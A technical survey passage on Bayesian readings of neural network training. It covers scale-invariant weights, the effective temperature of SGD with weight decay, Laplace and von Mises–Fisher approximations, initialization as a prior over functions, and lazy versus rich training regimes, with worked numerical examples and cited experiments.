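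The cancellation occurs whenever the prior density depends only on the length of w, so a heavy-tailed prior of this kind gives the same predictions as a Gaussian. Unequal variances within a group change the predictions. If x has standard deviation 1 and y has standard deviation 0.1, 94% of the prior lies within 45 degrees of the x axis, compared with 50% under equal variances. Multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor does not change the predictions.

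### Several groups

A real network has many scale-invariant groups, such as one weight vector per unit with batch normalization. Give group a the length r_a, the direction u_a and its own prior variance σ_a², and let ψ stand for the parameters that are not scale-invariant, such as the output layer. The same calculation gives

p(u₁, …, u_m, ψ | data) ∝ exp(−nL(u₁, …, u_m, ψ)) p(ψ),

with one uniform prior per sphere. Every σ_a cancels, even if they differ between layers. The directions of different groups are usually dependent in the posterior, because the loss couples them. The prior on ψ remains, so in a normalized network with one σ for all weights, σ affects predictions only through parameters such as the output layer.

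The cancellation has two exceptions. In residual networks, several layers add their outputs to a shared signal that later layers normalize. The contributing layers are scale-invariant only jointly, so the ratios of their prior variances matter. Normalization layers also add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance they normalize by. For a unit with 576 inputs of variance 1, this constant matters once σ falls to about 0.0001.

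### Where SGD with weight decay settles

Changing the weight decay coefficient does change the predictions of a normalized network trained with SGD. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive how it does so under a simple noise model. At length 1, every direction perpendicular to the weights has independent Gaussian gradient noise of variance q². At length r, both the gradient and its noise are r times smaller, so a small SGD step changes the direction by about

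−(η/r²)(∇L(u) + qξ),

where ξ is standard normal noise perpendicular to u. This is a Langevin step on the sphere with learning rate η/r². Langevin noise at temperature T would have standard deviation √(2Tη/r²), and setting this equal to qη/r² gives T = ηq²/(2r²). After a long run, the direction therefore has a distribution proportional to exp(−L(u)/T). Without a loss the random steps would spread the weights evenly over the sphere, so the base distribution is uniform, as in exact inference.

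The length r comes from the balance between decay and gradient steps. The noise has d − 1 perpendicular directions, so the squared gradient size is G² = (d − 1)q² when noise dominates, and the balanced length satisfies r⁴ = ηq²(d − 1)/(2λ). Substituting this gives

T = √(ηλq²/(2(d − 1))).

Doubling the weight decay λ raises the temperature T by a factor of √2. In exact inference, doubling the prior precision 1/σ² shortens the weights but does not affect the posterior over their directions. Weight decay on scale-invariant weights therefore sets a temperature, which determines how strongly the loss counts relative to the uniform prior.

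Weight decay can still be read as a Gaussian prior on the length of the weights. The two formulas combine to r² = T(d − 1)/λ, so r is the most probable length under a Gaussian of variance T/λ. At T = 1/n this variance is 1/(nλ), the usual conversion from weight decay to a prior. But T depends on λ, so doubling λ under SGD shortens the weights by only 16%, whereas doubling the prior precision shortens them by 29%.

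Weight decay affects the temperature because the size of minibatch noise depends on the length of the weights. In ordinary Langevin dynamics, the added noise has the same size at every length, and λ affects the long-run distribution only through its Gaussian factor, which controls the length. The same is true of SGD if we adjust the learning rate at every step to keep η/r² constant. Sadrtdinov and colleagues show that the temperature is then q²η/(2r²), which does not depend on λ.

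### Comparison with the Bayesian temperature

Exact inference requires T = 1/n. The temperature of SGD is G√(ηλ/2)/(d − 1). For a network with 43,692 weights, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and an assumed G = 1, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. With 50,000 training examples, 1/n is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so SGD would sample a posterior about 175 times too cold. G would have to be about 175 for the two temperatures to match.

If the loss were quadratic in every direction around its minimum, the average excess loss would be (d − 1)T/2, which is 0.0025 at the SGD temperature and 0.44 at the Bayesian temperature. A cold posterior can therefore fit the training data much more closely than the exact posterior.

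No fixed λ gives the right temperature for all datasets, because T does not depend on n when η, λ and the gradient noise are held constant. If we lower λ in proportion to 1/n, as a fixed Gaussian prior requires, then four times as much data halves T, while the Bayesian temperature falls by a factor of four. Matching it would require λ to fall as 1/n². T also depends on the batch size. Since q² is inversely proportional to batch size, a batch four times as large halves T.

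### What the experiments tested

Sadrtdinov and colleagues first simulated a problem with three weights and loss 1 + μ·u, where μ is a fixed unit vector. They ran noisy gradient descent for two million steps at each combination of 17 learning rates and 17 decay strengths. The average loss and the entropy, which measures how widely the directions spread, matched those of the distribution proportional to exp(−L/T).

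They then trained a narrow 18-layer residual network with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps per run. To make it fully scale-invariant, they removed the trainable parameters from the normalization layers and froze the output layer. The measured length followed the formula closely except at large η and λ. The noise variance q² varied, mainly with the product ηλ, although the theory assumes it is constant. Using the measured q², they found that T usually rose with η and λ. At λ = 0.1, however, T fell as η increased from 0.1 to about 0.3 and then rose again.

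For the distribution itself they had only an indirect test. They estimated the entropy S of the weights from 1,000 saved weight vectors and checked the predicted relation

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2.

It held to within 3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The largest errors for a network with four convolutional layers were 17.6% and 23.3%, which the researchers attribute partly to noisy entropy estimates.

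This agreement does not support the formula exp(−L/T), because the relation holds for any stationary distribution that obeys the scaling symmetry. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) proves this by rescaling a whole training run. If the starting weights are multiplied by 2, the learning rate by 4 and λ by 1/4, then 1 − ηλ is unchanged, the gradients are half as large, and each step is twice as long. With the same minibatches, the new weights are twice the old ones at every step, so their directions are identical. The entropy changes only because the sphere is larger, and this change gives the relation above.

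For the same reason, λ alone cannot be read as a prior. A run with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 and its rescaled copy with η = 0.4 and λ = 0.000125 make the same predictions throughout training, but on CIFAR-10 the conversion σ² = 1/(nλ) gives them prior variances of 0.04 and 0.16. In Itin's CIFAR-10 tests, SGD runs with the same ηλ had squared weight lengths proportional to η to within a few percent, over a hundredfold range of η.

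### Uneven noise and unequal groups

Real minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Sadrtdinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Chaudhari and Soatto that the stationary distribution is then exp(−Φ/T₀), where the function Φ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic. T₀ is proportional to the learning rate in ordinary training. If we wrote this distribution as a likelihood exp(−L/T) times a remaining factor, that factor could not be a prior, because it would depend on the covariance of the minibatch gradients and therefore on the training data.

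The distribution of trained weights can differ greatly from a Bayesian posterior, which is narrower where the curvature is higher. Near a minimum, a direction with curvature h and noise variance q_h² has temperature T_h = ηq_h²/(2r²), and the weights spread along it with variance T_h/h. Itin shows that when a small network learns noisy labels from a teacher network of the same form, the noise variance at the teacher's weights is exactly proportional to the curvature. The curvature then cancels, so the weights spread equally in all curved directions.

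Groups of weights can have different temperatures as well. Each group reaches its own balanced length, so T depends on the group's q² and number of weights. If two filters have the same q², one with 576 weights has 2.8 times the temperature of one with 4,608 weights. Under exact inference, both have T = 1/n.

If the loss couples such groups, no single temperature describes them. Itin simulated two coupled spheres whose noise temperatures differed by factors of 2.1 and 4.2. The weights circulated as well as wandering back and forth, so a run differed statistically from the same run played backwards. The strength of the circulation agreed with the theory to within 2%. Ordinary Langevin dynamics has no such circulation in the limit of small steps.

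In the teacher experiment, the lengths of four hidden units differed by up to a factor of 8. Predictions based on one shared effective learning rate were off by up to a factor of 9. A calculation that treated all the units jointly, using their measured lengths and noise, was accurate to about 1% at ηλ = 0.001.

### Finite steps

The formula for T also assumes very small steps. Consider a single direction with displacement x from the minimum and curvature h, and let a = η/r² be the effective learning rate. One step gives

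x ← (1 − ah)x − aqξ.

The variance of x stops changing when it equals aq²/(h(2 − ah)). The temperature of this direction, h times the variance, is therefore

T_h = (aq²/2)/(1 − ah/2).

Directions with higher curvature have a higher effective temperature, even when the noise is isotropic. For learning rate a and curvature h, the temperature at ah = 1 is twice its small-step value, and it diverges at ah = 2, where gradient descent becomes unstable. To first order in a, the weights follow a Gibbs distribution for the modified loss L − (a/4)‖∇L‖².

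Itin tested the formula on a 51-dimensional sphere with curvatures between 5 and 100. With the sharpest direction at up to 95% of the stability limit, most measured variances agreed with the formula to within 0.7%. The small-step formula was wrong by up to a factor of 20.

The CIFAR-10 networks agreed less well with the theory. Along the three sharpest directions, the weights varied 1.3 to 2.4 times as much as the small-step theory predicts. The corrected formula accounted for this excess up to about half the stability limit. Between 70% and 95% of the limit, the variance was only half what the formula predicts, which Itin attributes to effects outside the quadratic approximation. With momentum or AdamW, the sharpest direction stayed below 13% of the limit, so the correction was negligible.

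*Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (Kodryan, Lobacheva et al., 2022) gives an example in which the loss settles above its minimum without any minibatch noise. The loss is the sum of three copies of the two-weight loss, multiplied by 1, 2 and 4, each with its own pair of weights. With the total length of the weights fixed at 1, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 1/7, the reciprocal of the sum of the multipliers. At a learning rate of 0.2, the loss fluctuates around a level of about 1. The formula for T gives zero when q = 0, so it would wrongly predict convergence to the minimum.

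In the image classifiers that Kodryan and colleagues trained on a sphere, low effective learning rates led to convergence, medium ones to a loss that fluctuated around a steady level, and high ones to divergence. A stationary distribution plausibly describes only the medium range. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues widened their residual network until it could fit all the training data, the stationary description also stopped applying at low effective learning rates. The gradient noise kept shrinking and the loss kept falling, so the temperature tended to zero. They used a narrow network in their main experiments partly to avoid this, but large networks in practice often fit their training data.

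### Networks that are only partly invariant

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also trained a more realistic residual network with 176,152 weights, of which 1,600 were not scale-invariant. The formula consistently underestimated the length of the weight vector, because the gradient was no longer exactly perpendicular to it. The entropy relation held to within 8.6%. Itin attributes part of such errors to the trainable output layer. The rescaling argument remains exact if only the invariant weights get the new learning rate and weight decay, but fails if the output layer gets them too.

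The small constant in batch normalization can also bring back the ordinary effect of decay. If a filter stops receiving gradients, decay keeps shrinking it until its output variance is no longer large compared with the constant, and its length then affects the normalized output. Itin measured this effect on a scale from 0, for a filter whose length has no effect, to 1, for a filter without normalization. In the realistic network, the median value for the least invariant filter was 0.36.

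### A separate prior for each group

The prior variances of scale-invariant groups of weights have no effect in exact inference, but they affect the error bars of the linearised Laplace method, because its linear approximation to the network is not scale-invariant. Moving a weight vector of length k by a small perpendicular distance σ turns it by about σ/k radians, so the same prior variance allows less change in direction when the weights are longer.

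Consider one weight direction, and let j be the derivative of the output and h the curvature of the total loss when the weights have length 1. At length k the derivative is j/k and the curvature is h/k². The variance of the prediction is then

(j/k)²/(h/k² + 1/σ²) = j²/(h + k²/σ²).

With j = 1, h = 10 and σ = 1, the variance is 0.091 for weights of length 1 and 0.0091 for weights of length 10, although the two networks compute the same function. The variance stays the same if σ is proportional to the weight length k. Antorán and colleagues recommend choosing σ separately for each normalized group by maximizing the evidence. This makes σ proportional to k, because both terms of their evidence formula depend on σ and k only through σ/k. A single σ for all parameters cannot scale with k in this way, because the parameters that are not scale-invariant also constrain it.

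The evidence calculation needs a second correction. It assumes that the trained weights minimize the penalized loss, which no weights can do in a normalized network. The linear approximation has a convex loss with a minimum, so Antorán and colleagues calculate the evidence at that minimum. In a test with a network of 2,600 weights, the uncorrected method produced error bars wider than the spread of the data, and the correction fixed this.

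A fixed rule would also make the error bars independent of length. Under a uniform prior on the sphere, a random direction has variance 1/d along any axis. Setting σ² for each group to its mean squared weight, k²/d, gives the linear model the same angular variance.

### Approximate posteriors on spheres

We can define the approximate posterior on the sphere instead of correcting a Gaussian approximation. Gaussians are awkward here because, in many dimensions, small independent noise on each weight adds up to a long noise vector. Suppose a unit has 576 weights with a mean vector of length 1, and we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each weight. The noise vector has a typical length of 2.4, so a typical sample points about 67 degrees away from the mean.

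*Geometric-Aware Variational Inference* (Brito, 2025) approximates the posterior over each unit's weight direction u with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density on the sphere is proportional to exp(cμ·u). The distribution is uniform at c = 0 and concentrates around the direction μ as c grows. Each unit has its own μ and a uniform prior, which by the calculation above is the same prior over directions that an isotropic Gaussian gives when the weights are scale-invariant. Training maximizes the expected log-likelihood minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, the standard objective of variational inference.

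Sampling directions during training would be cumbersome, so the method adds Gaussian noise to the input of each unit instead. For a unit with D incoming weights and noise of relative standard deviation s, the divergence is approximately

((D − 1)/2) log(1 + D/((D − 1)s²)).

For D = 576 this is 200 at s = 1 and 463 at s = 0.5. Halving the noise therefore raises it by 264 units of log-likelihood, or 0.005 per example on 50,000 examples, and training halves the noise only if the fit improves by more than that. Each layer learns its own s.

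In tests where a network had to recover a known teacher's weight direction from noisy data, the cosine similarity between the learned and true directions was above 0.9 in all settings. On CIFAR-10, Brito reports a calibration error 5.6 times lower than that of baseline networks, and better accuracy. Other kinds of injected noise can also improve calibration, so the comparison with a baseline does not show how much of the improvement comes from using a sphere.

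As Brito summarizes them, earlier methods either separated length from direction but kept Gaussians for both, or restricted the weights to a sphere without deriving a matching penalty. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is also limited because it has a single peak and spreads equally in all directions around it, whereas the exact posterior is narrow in directions that the data constrain and wide in the others. Giving each unit an independent distribution also leaves out the dependence between groups that the loss creates in the exact posterior.

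## The initialization distribution as a prior over functions

The long-run distribution of SGD does not depend on where the weights start. Most training runs end before reaching it, and many stop soon after the network fits its data, so the starting weights can still affect the result. If training changed the starting weights only as much as the data required, as it does in linear models, the initialization distribution would act as a prior.

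### Linear models

Take the model f(x) = w·x with two weights, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a single noiseless example with input x = (1, 2) and target y = 2. The gradient of the loss ½(w·x − 2)² is (w·x − 2)x, which is always a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent therefore never changes the component of the weights along the perpendicular direction (2, −1). It stops at

w = (0.4, 0.8) + c(2, −1),

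where c(2, −1) is the component that the starting weights already had in that direction. For example, a run that starts at (1, 1) has c = 0.2 and ends at (0.8, 0.6).

Bayes' rule gives the same distribution. The example restricts the weights to the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. On that line, the standard normal prior is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on (0.4, 0.8), the point closest to the origin. The trained weights have the same centre, and they have variance 1 along the line because the starting weights did. Each run therefore produces an exact posterior sample. At the new input (1, 0), the trained networks and the posterior both predict a mean of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.89. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) credit this result for linear regression to Alexander Matthews and colleagues (2017).

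The result also holds for SGD and momentum, because their steps are combinations of the training inputs, but it fails for Adam, whose rescaling makes every step in this example a multiple of (1, 1). A run that starts at zero ends at (0.67, 0.67). Over random starts, the end points are also centred at (0.67, 0.67), and their variance along the line is 1.11 instead of 1. The prior and the data are the same as before, so the posterior is too, and Adam's end points are not samples from it.

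### Noisy data

If the target contains measurement noise, fitting it exactly leaves too little uncertainty. The sample-then-optimize method, which *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) also credits to Matthews and colleagues, corrects this for linear models. It draws starting weights w₀ from the prior, adds fresh noise ε to the target with the same variance s² as the measurement noise, and minimizes

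(y + ε − w·x)²/(2s²) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

With s = σ = 1 in the example, the minimum is w₀ + x(y + ε − w₀·x)/6. The component along (2, −1) again keeps its starting value. Along (1, 2), the starting weights contribute a variance of 1/36 and the added noise contributes 5/36, which sum to the correct posterior variance of 1/6. Without the added noise, the variance would be only 1/36. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the method to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille and carries out the minimization with SGD.

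Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero instead of w₀. With that penalty and the same target, every run that converged would end at the posterior mode (0.33, 0.67), wherever it started. Weight decay therefore removes the variation that comes from the starting weights, even in a linear model.

### Wide networks trained in all layers

Training produces posterior samples in the linear model but not in a very wide network in the lazy regime, even though such a network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. This is because two quantities that are equal in the linear model differ in the network. One is K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ over random starting weights. The other is the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs, which determines how much a training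 step on x changes the output at x′. In the linear model with standard normal weights, both equal x·x′.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from an earlier result for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. If f₀ is the starting function, X the training inputs and Y their targets, the trained function is

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y).

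The randomly initialized functions have covariance K, but training corrects them using Θ. The result is a sample from the posterior only if the two kernels are proportional, and they are not, because Θ equals K plus a contribution from every layer before the last.

We can calculate the difference for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, scaled so that its output at initialization has variance 1 for inputs of length 1. We train on one such input with target y and predict the output at another, at an angle of 60 degrees to the first. K between the two inputs is 0.609 and Θ is 0.942, while Θ between an input and itself is 2.

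| Method | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 0.471y | 0.648 |
| Posterior with prior covariance K | 0.609y | 0.629 |
| Posterior with prior covariance Θ | 0.471y | 1.556 |

An ensemble of such networks has the mean of one posterior and nearly the variance of another.

Training only the last layer gives exact samples from the posterior under a prior with covariance K, but leaves the earlier layers random. He et al. instead train all layers and add a fixed random function to each network's output. They draw a second set of starting weights, set its last layer to zero, and multiply it by the gradient of the output at the network's own starting weights. The added function has covariance Θ − K, so the starting output has covariance Θ, and training then yields exact posterior samples in the infinite-width limit. For noisy data, they also add noise to the targets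 and penalize distance from the starting weights, as in the linear case.

In a one-dimensional regression problem with 20 training points, the corrected ensemble reproduced the exact posterior for covariance Θ, while a standard ensemble was overconfident away from the data. In predicting flight delays, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on flights close in time to the training data, but their accuracy declined less on later flights. In a test that mixed handwritten digits with images of letters, which were absent from the training data, the corrected ensembles had over 15% lower error on confident predictions. They had no clear advantage in a similar test with colour photographs.

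The correction makes the ensemble Bayesian by changing the prior to one with covariance Θ, so the prior differs from the distribution of functions that the network computes at initialization. He and colleagues note that their analysis is limited to the lazy regime.

### The probability of a function under random weights

Outside the lazy regime there is no formula for the trained function, but we can compare the functions that training finds with those that random weights produce. For a classifier on a finite set of inputs, a function f is a list of labels, one for each input. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with weights drawn from the initialization distribution computes f. P is a prior over functions, and it can give some functions far more probability than others.

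One example is a single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its 127 nonzero inputs can be labelled in about 1.7 × 10³⁸ ways. The unit labels them all 0 whenever all seven weights are negative. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, this has probability 1/128, compared with 6 × 10⁻³⁹ if all labellings were equally likely. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that the number of inputs such a unit labels 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 127. The all-0 labelling is therefore as probable as all the labellings with exactly 64 inputs labelled 1 combined, of which there are up to 10³⁷.

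A general bound from algorithmic information theory suggests that the same kind of bias exists in larger networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b).

Here C(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound prevents complicated functions from having high probability, but it does not guarantee that simple functions have high probability, because a uniform distribution also satisfies it. Whether a network is biased toward simplicity is therefore an empirical question. Mingard and colleagues cite measurements on several networks in which P(f) fell steeply with complexity. They also cite an exception in tanh networks with a large enough weight variance, where the bias disappears as depth grows. Even where this bias exists, it helps only if the true function is simple.

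### Comparing SGD with Bayesian probabilities

Mingard and colleagues asked whether SGD finds each function with the probability that Bayes' rule would give it. They ruled out any function that mislabels a training example. The Bayesian probability of each remaining function is its prior probability P(f) divided by the total prior probability of all the remaining functions, so the odds between any two of them are the same as in the prior.

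To estimate the SGD probabilities, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from random initializations. Each run stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly. They then recorded the labels that each network gave to a small test set, usually of 100 examples, and counted how often each list of labels appeared.

The experiments estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches a randomly initialized network in the limit of infinite width, because drawing random weights until some fitted 10,000 images was not feasible. For squared error, the posterior of the Gaussian process has an exact formula, so a million samples were drawn from it and their outputs converted to labels. Cross-entropy required a further approximation called expectation propagation.

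Each task was to sort inputs into two classes. The inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST (odd or even), clothing images from Fashion-MNIST (split into two groups), film reviews (positive or negative), and a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. The architectures were fully connected networks, convolutional networks, and a recurrent network for the reviews.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 digits. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of the 100 test images, a few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 of these labellings, or functions, in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88%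 for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture, through P(f), is the main reason networks generalize, and that SGD makes only second-order changes.

These changes were largest when 20% of the training images had random labels. The functions found by both methods still had 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the probability under the optimizer. The test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Random labels require a more complicated function, and the Bayesian probabilities then favour particular functions less strongly. Agreement also weakened with fewer training examples.

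Training settings that do not appear in Bayes' rule also mattered. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Changing the optimizer changed the distribution of functions too.

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for the agreement. The Bayesian probability of a function measures the volume of weights that compute it, while the SGD probability measures the volume of starting points from which training reaches it. If the first volume varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, training should usually reach the functions with larger volumes from more starting points, even if the two volumes aren't equal.

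### Objections to the comparison

Part of the agreement follows from accuracy alone. Only 166,751 of the 10³⁰ labellings contain three or fewer errors, and any classifier that gets about 98% of images right will usually produce one of them. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly a product of 100 factors, each determined by the error rate on one image. The close match between the two methods therefore mostly means that they tend to misclassify the same images.

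Agreement in ranking is also weaker than agreement in probability. Suppose the Gaussian process misclassifies a hard image 10% of the time and SGD misclassifies it 50% of the time. A sampler that follows Bayes' rule must reproduce the odds of an error, but these are 1 to 9 under the Gaussian process and 1 to 1 under SGD. The two methods' probabilities still agree within a factor of five, which looks close on a plot that covers many orders of magnitude.

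Mingard and colleagues reply that they are explaining why networks with more weights than examples generalize at all, and that how to improve a network that already works is a separate question. A factor of ten is small when the probabilities of functions span hundreds of orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable defence of their explanation of generalization. It does not show that an ensemble of trained networks represents uncertainty correctly, although they suggest that their results support using ensembles for this purpose.

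The Gaussian process also cannot learn features from the data, because the architecture fixes its covariance. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers for this reason, and they cite evidence that the Gaussian process accurately describes the prior of finite networks. However, their tasks are easy enough for a fixed covariance to work well, so feature learning could make little difference. The posterior of a finite network can itself involve feature learning, and their experiments do not measure it.

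### Drawing weights at random

We can sample exactly from the posterior for noiseless labels, without the Gaussian process, by drawing weights from the initialization distribution and keeping only those that fit the training data. This procedure, called Guess and Check, is practical only for tiny datasets, because a random labelling of 16 images with two classes is correct with probability 1/65,536, and each further image halves that probability.

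Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that Guess and Check generalizes about as well as SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume than those that do not. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. But weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the network fits the data, and SGD almost stops. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of Guess and Check hardly changed.

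This is strong evidence against reading the initialization distribution as a prior over functions. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU layer does not change the labels the network assigns, so uniform starting weights of different sizes induce the same prior over classifiers. If training followed Bayes' rule, they would give the same results. In further tests, increasing width improved accuracy under SGD but not under Guess and Check, while increasing depth reduced accuracy under both.

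Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended such tests to ten classes and up to 600 images. They used networks in which each weight is either 1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm, Wang–Landau sampling, flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations it has visited less often, which lets it reach settings that random guessing would almost never find.

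For a network with about 76,000 weights on MNIST, gradient training did better than random sampling at every size:

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead falls from 27.4 to 6.7 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues infer that the optimizer's bias matters most with little data and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss weights often generalize at least as well as weights from a carefully tuned SGD run. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found very high test accuracy for typical weights that fit a small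 two-dimensional dataset of spirals.

The trend depends on how we measure the gap. Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images, and 2.2 times as many at 600. For some of the other networks, SGD's lead in percentage points also stopped shrinking between 300 and 600 images. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

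In one setting, theory shows that the prior can lack any useful preference. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, where the model is a product of weight matrices. Each entry in the product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many terms, and the entries become independent Gaussians. Measuring some combinations of the entries then provides no information about the rest, as with the direction (2, −1) in the linear example. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better on the unmeasured part than a random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer version of the problem, so its preference for low rank must come from training.

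Depth has the opposite effect to width. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, a deep model's prior already favours it and Guess and Check becomes nearly perfect. Experiments on 5 by 5 matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both results. The theorem on width assumes a fixed tolerance for fitting the data and an activation with f(−x) = −f(x), which excludes ReLU.

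Random sampling and training may find different weights even when they generalize equally well. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic in these two ways. After both also memorized examples with wrong answers, test accuracy on the original task stayed at about 95% for the sampled networks but fell to about 75% for those trained with AdamW.

### Volumes of trained solutions

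In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, because gradient descent narrows the distribution of weights exponentially in the curvature of the loss, while Bayes' rule narrows it only in roughly inverse proportion. For example, suppose two weights start from standard normal distributions and have losses w²/2 and 4w²/2. After gradient descent with very small steps for one unit of time, their variances are 0.135 and 0.0003. If we choose a temperature at which the posterior variance of the first weight is also 0.135, that of the second is 0.038, over 100 times larger than after training.

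They propose a weaker hypothesis that allows such errors within a region of good solutions. Under this hypothesis, the total probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's probability under the initialization distribution. These initialization probabilities are extremely small. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the chance of drawing weights that behave almost identically to the trained ones as 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

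Their method measures how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's predictions change noticeably. It usually underestimates the volume by an unknown amount. In a test on CIFAR-10, they trained one image classifier normally and another with an added objective that made it do badly on held-out images while still fitting the training set. The second network had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts.

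This result shows that a solution that generalizes badly can occupy less volume, but not that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Testing that would require measuring the total probability of the starting weights from which training leads to a given solution, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest as future work.

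## Why initialization scale does not act as a prior variance

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, the scale of the initial weights affected what SGD learned but not the prior over classifiers. If the initialization distribution were a prior, its variance would control how much weight the prior has relative to the data. A small model with an exact solution shows that the initial scale instead determines which kind of solution training is biased toward.

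### Lazy and rich training

A network in the lazy regime behaves like its linear approximation because it can fit the data while its weights barely move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, explain when this happens by comparing two effects of a gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction, and it changes the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the derivatives change noticeably. Let h(w) be the output on the training inputs, y the targets and w₀ the starting weights. For squared error, training is lazy if

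C = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖h″(w₀)‖ / ‖h′(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1.

When a network starts with output zero, multiplying its output by a large number α leaves the first factor unchanged, multiplies the second by α and multiplies the denominator by α², so C shrinks as 1/α. The derivatives are α times larger, so the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the data, and the derivatives hardly change over such a short distance. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights move by at most a constant times 1/α and the trained function differs from the linear approximation's trained function by an amount of the same order.

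Enlarging the starting weights has the same effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q. Increasing the width can also make training lazy. For a network with one hidden layer of N units, C falls as 1/√N under standard scaling, but the bound on C does not shrink under mean-field scaling.

In the lazy regime, squared-error training selects the fit whose weights are closest to the starting weights, as in a linear model. In the rich regime, the derivatives change substantially during training, and the network's internal features change with them. Chizat and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on data from a teacher network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. The test error grew with the variance of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. Deep convolutional image classifiers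 also became less accurate as they became lazy, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods.

### A model with an exact solution

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a linear model f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ whose coefficients are differences of squares,

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

The trained weights are u and v, and all of them start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero whatever the value of α. The model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in the result comes from training u and v instead of β.

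Take a single example with input x and target y, and let r = y − f(x) be the error that remains at a given time. With very small steps on the loss ½r², the weights follow

duᵢ/dt = 2xᵢr uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2xᵢr vᵢ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If ν is four times the integral of r over time, then uᵢ = α exp(νxᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α exp(−νxᵢ/2), which gives

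βᵢ = α²(exp(νxᵢ) − exp(−νxᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ).

Training stops when the model fits the example, and this condition determines ν. With several examples, νxᵢ becomes a sum with one unknown per example.

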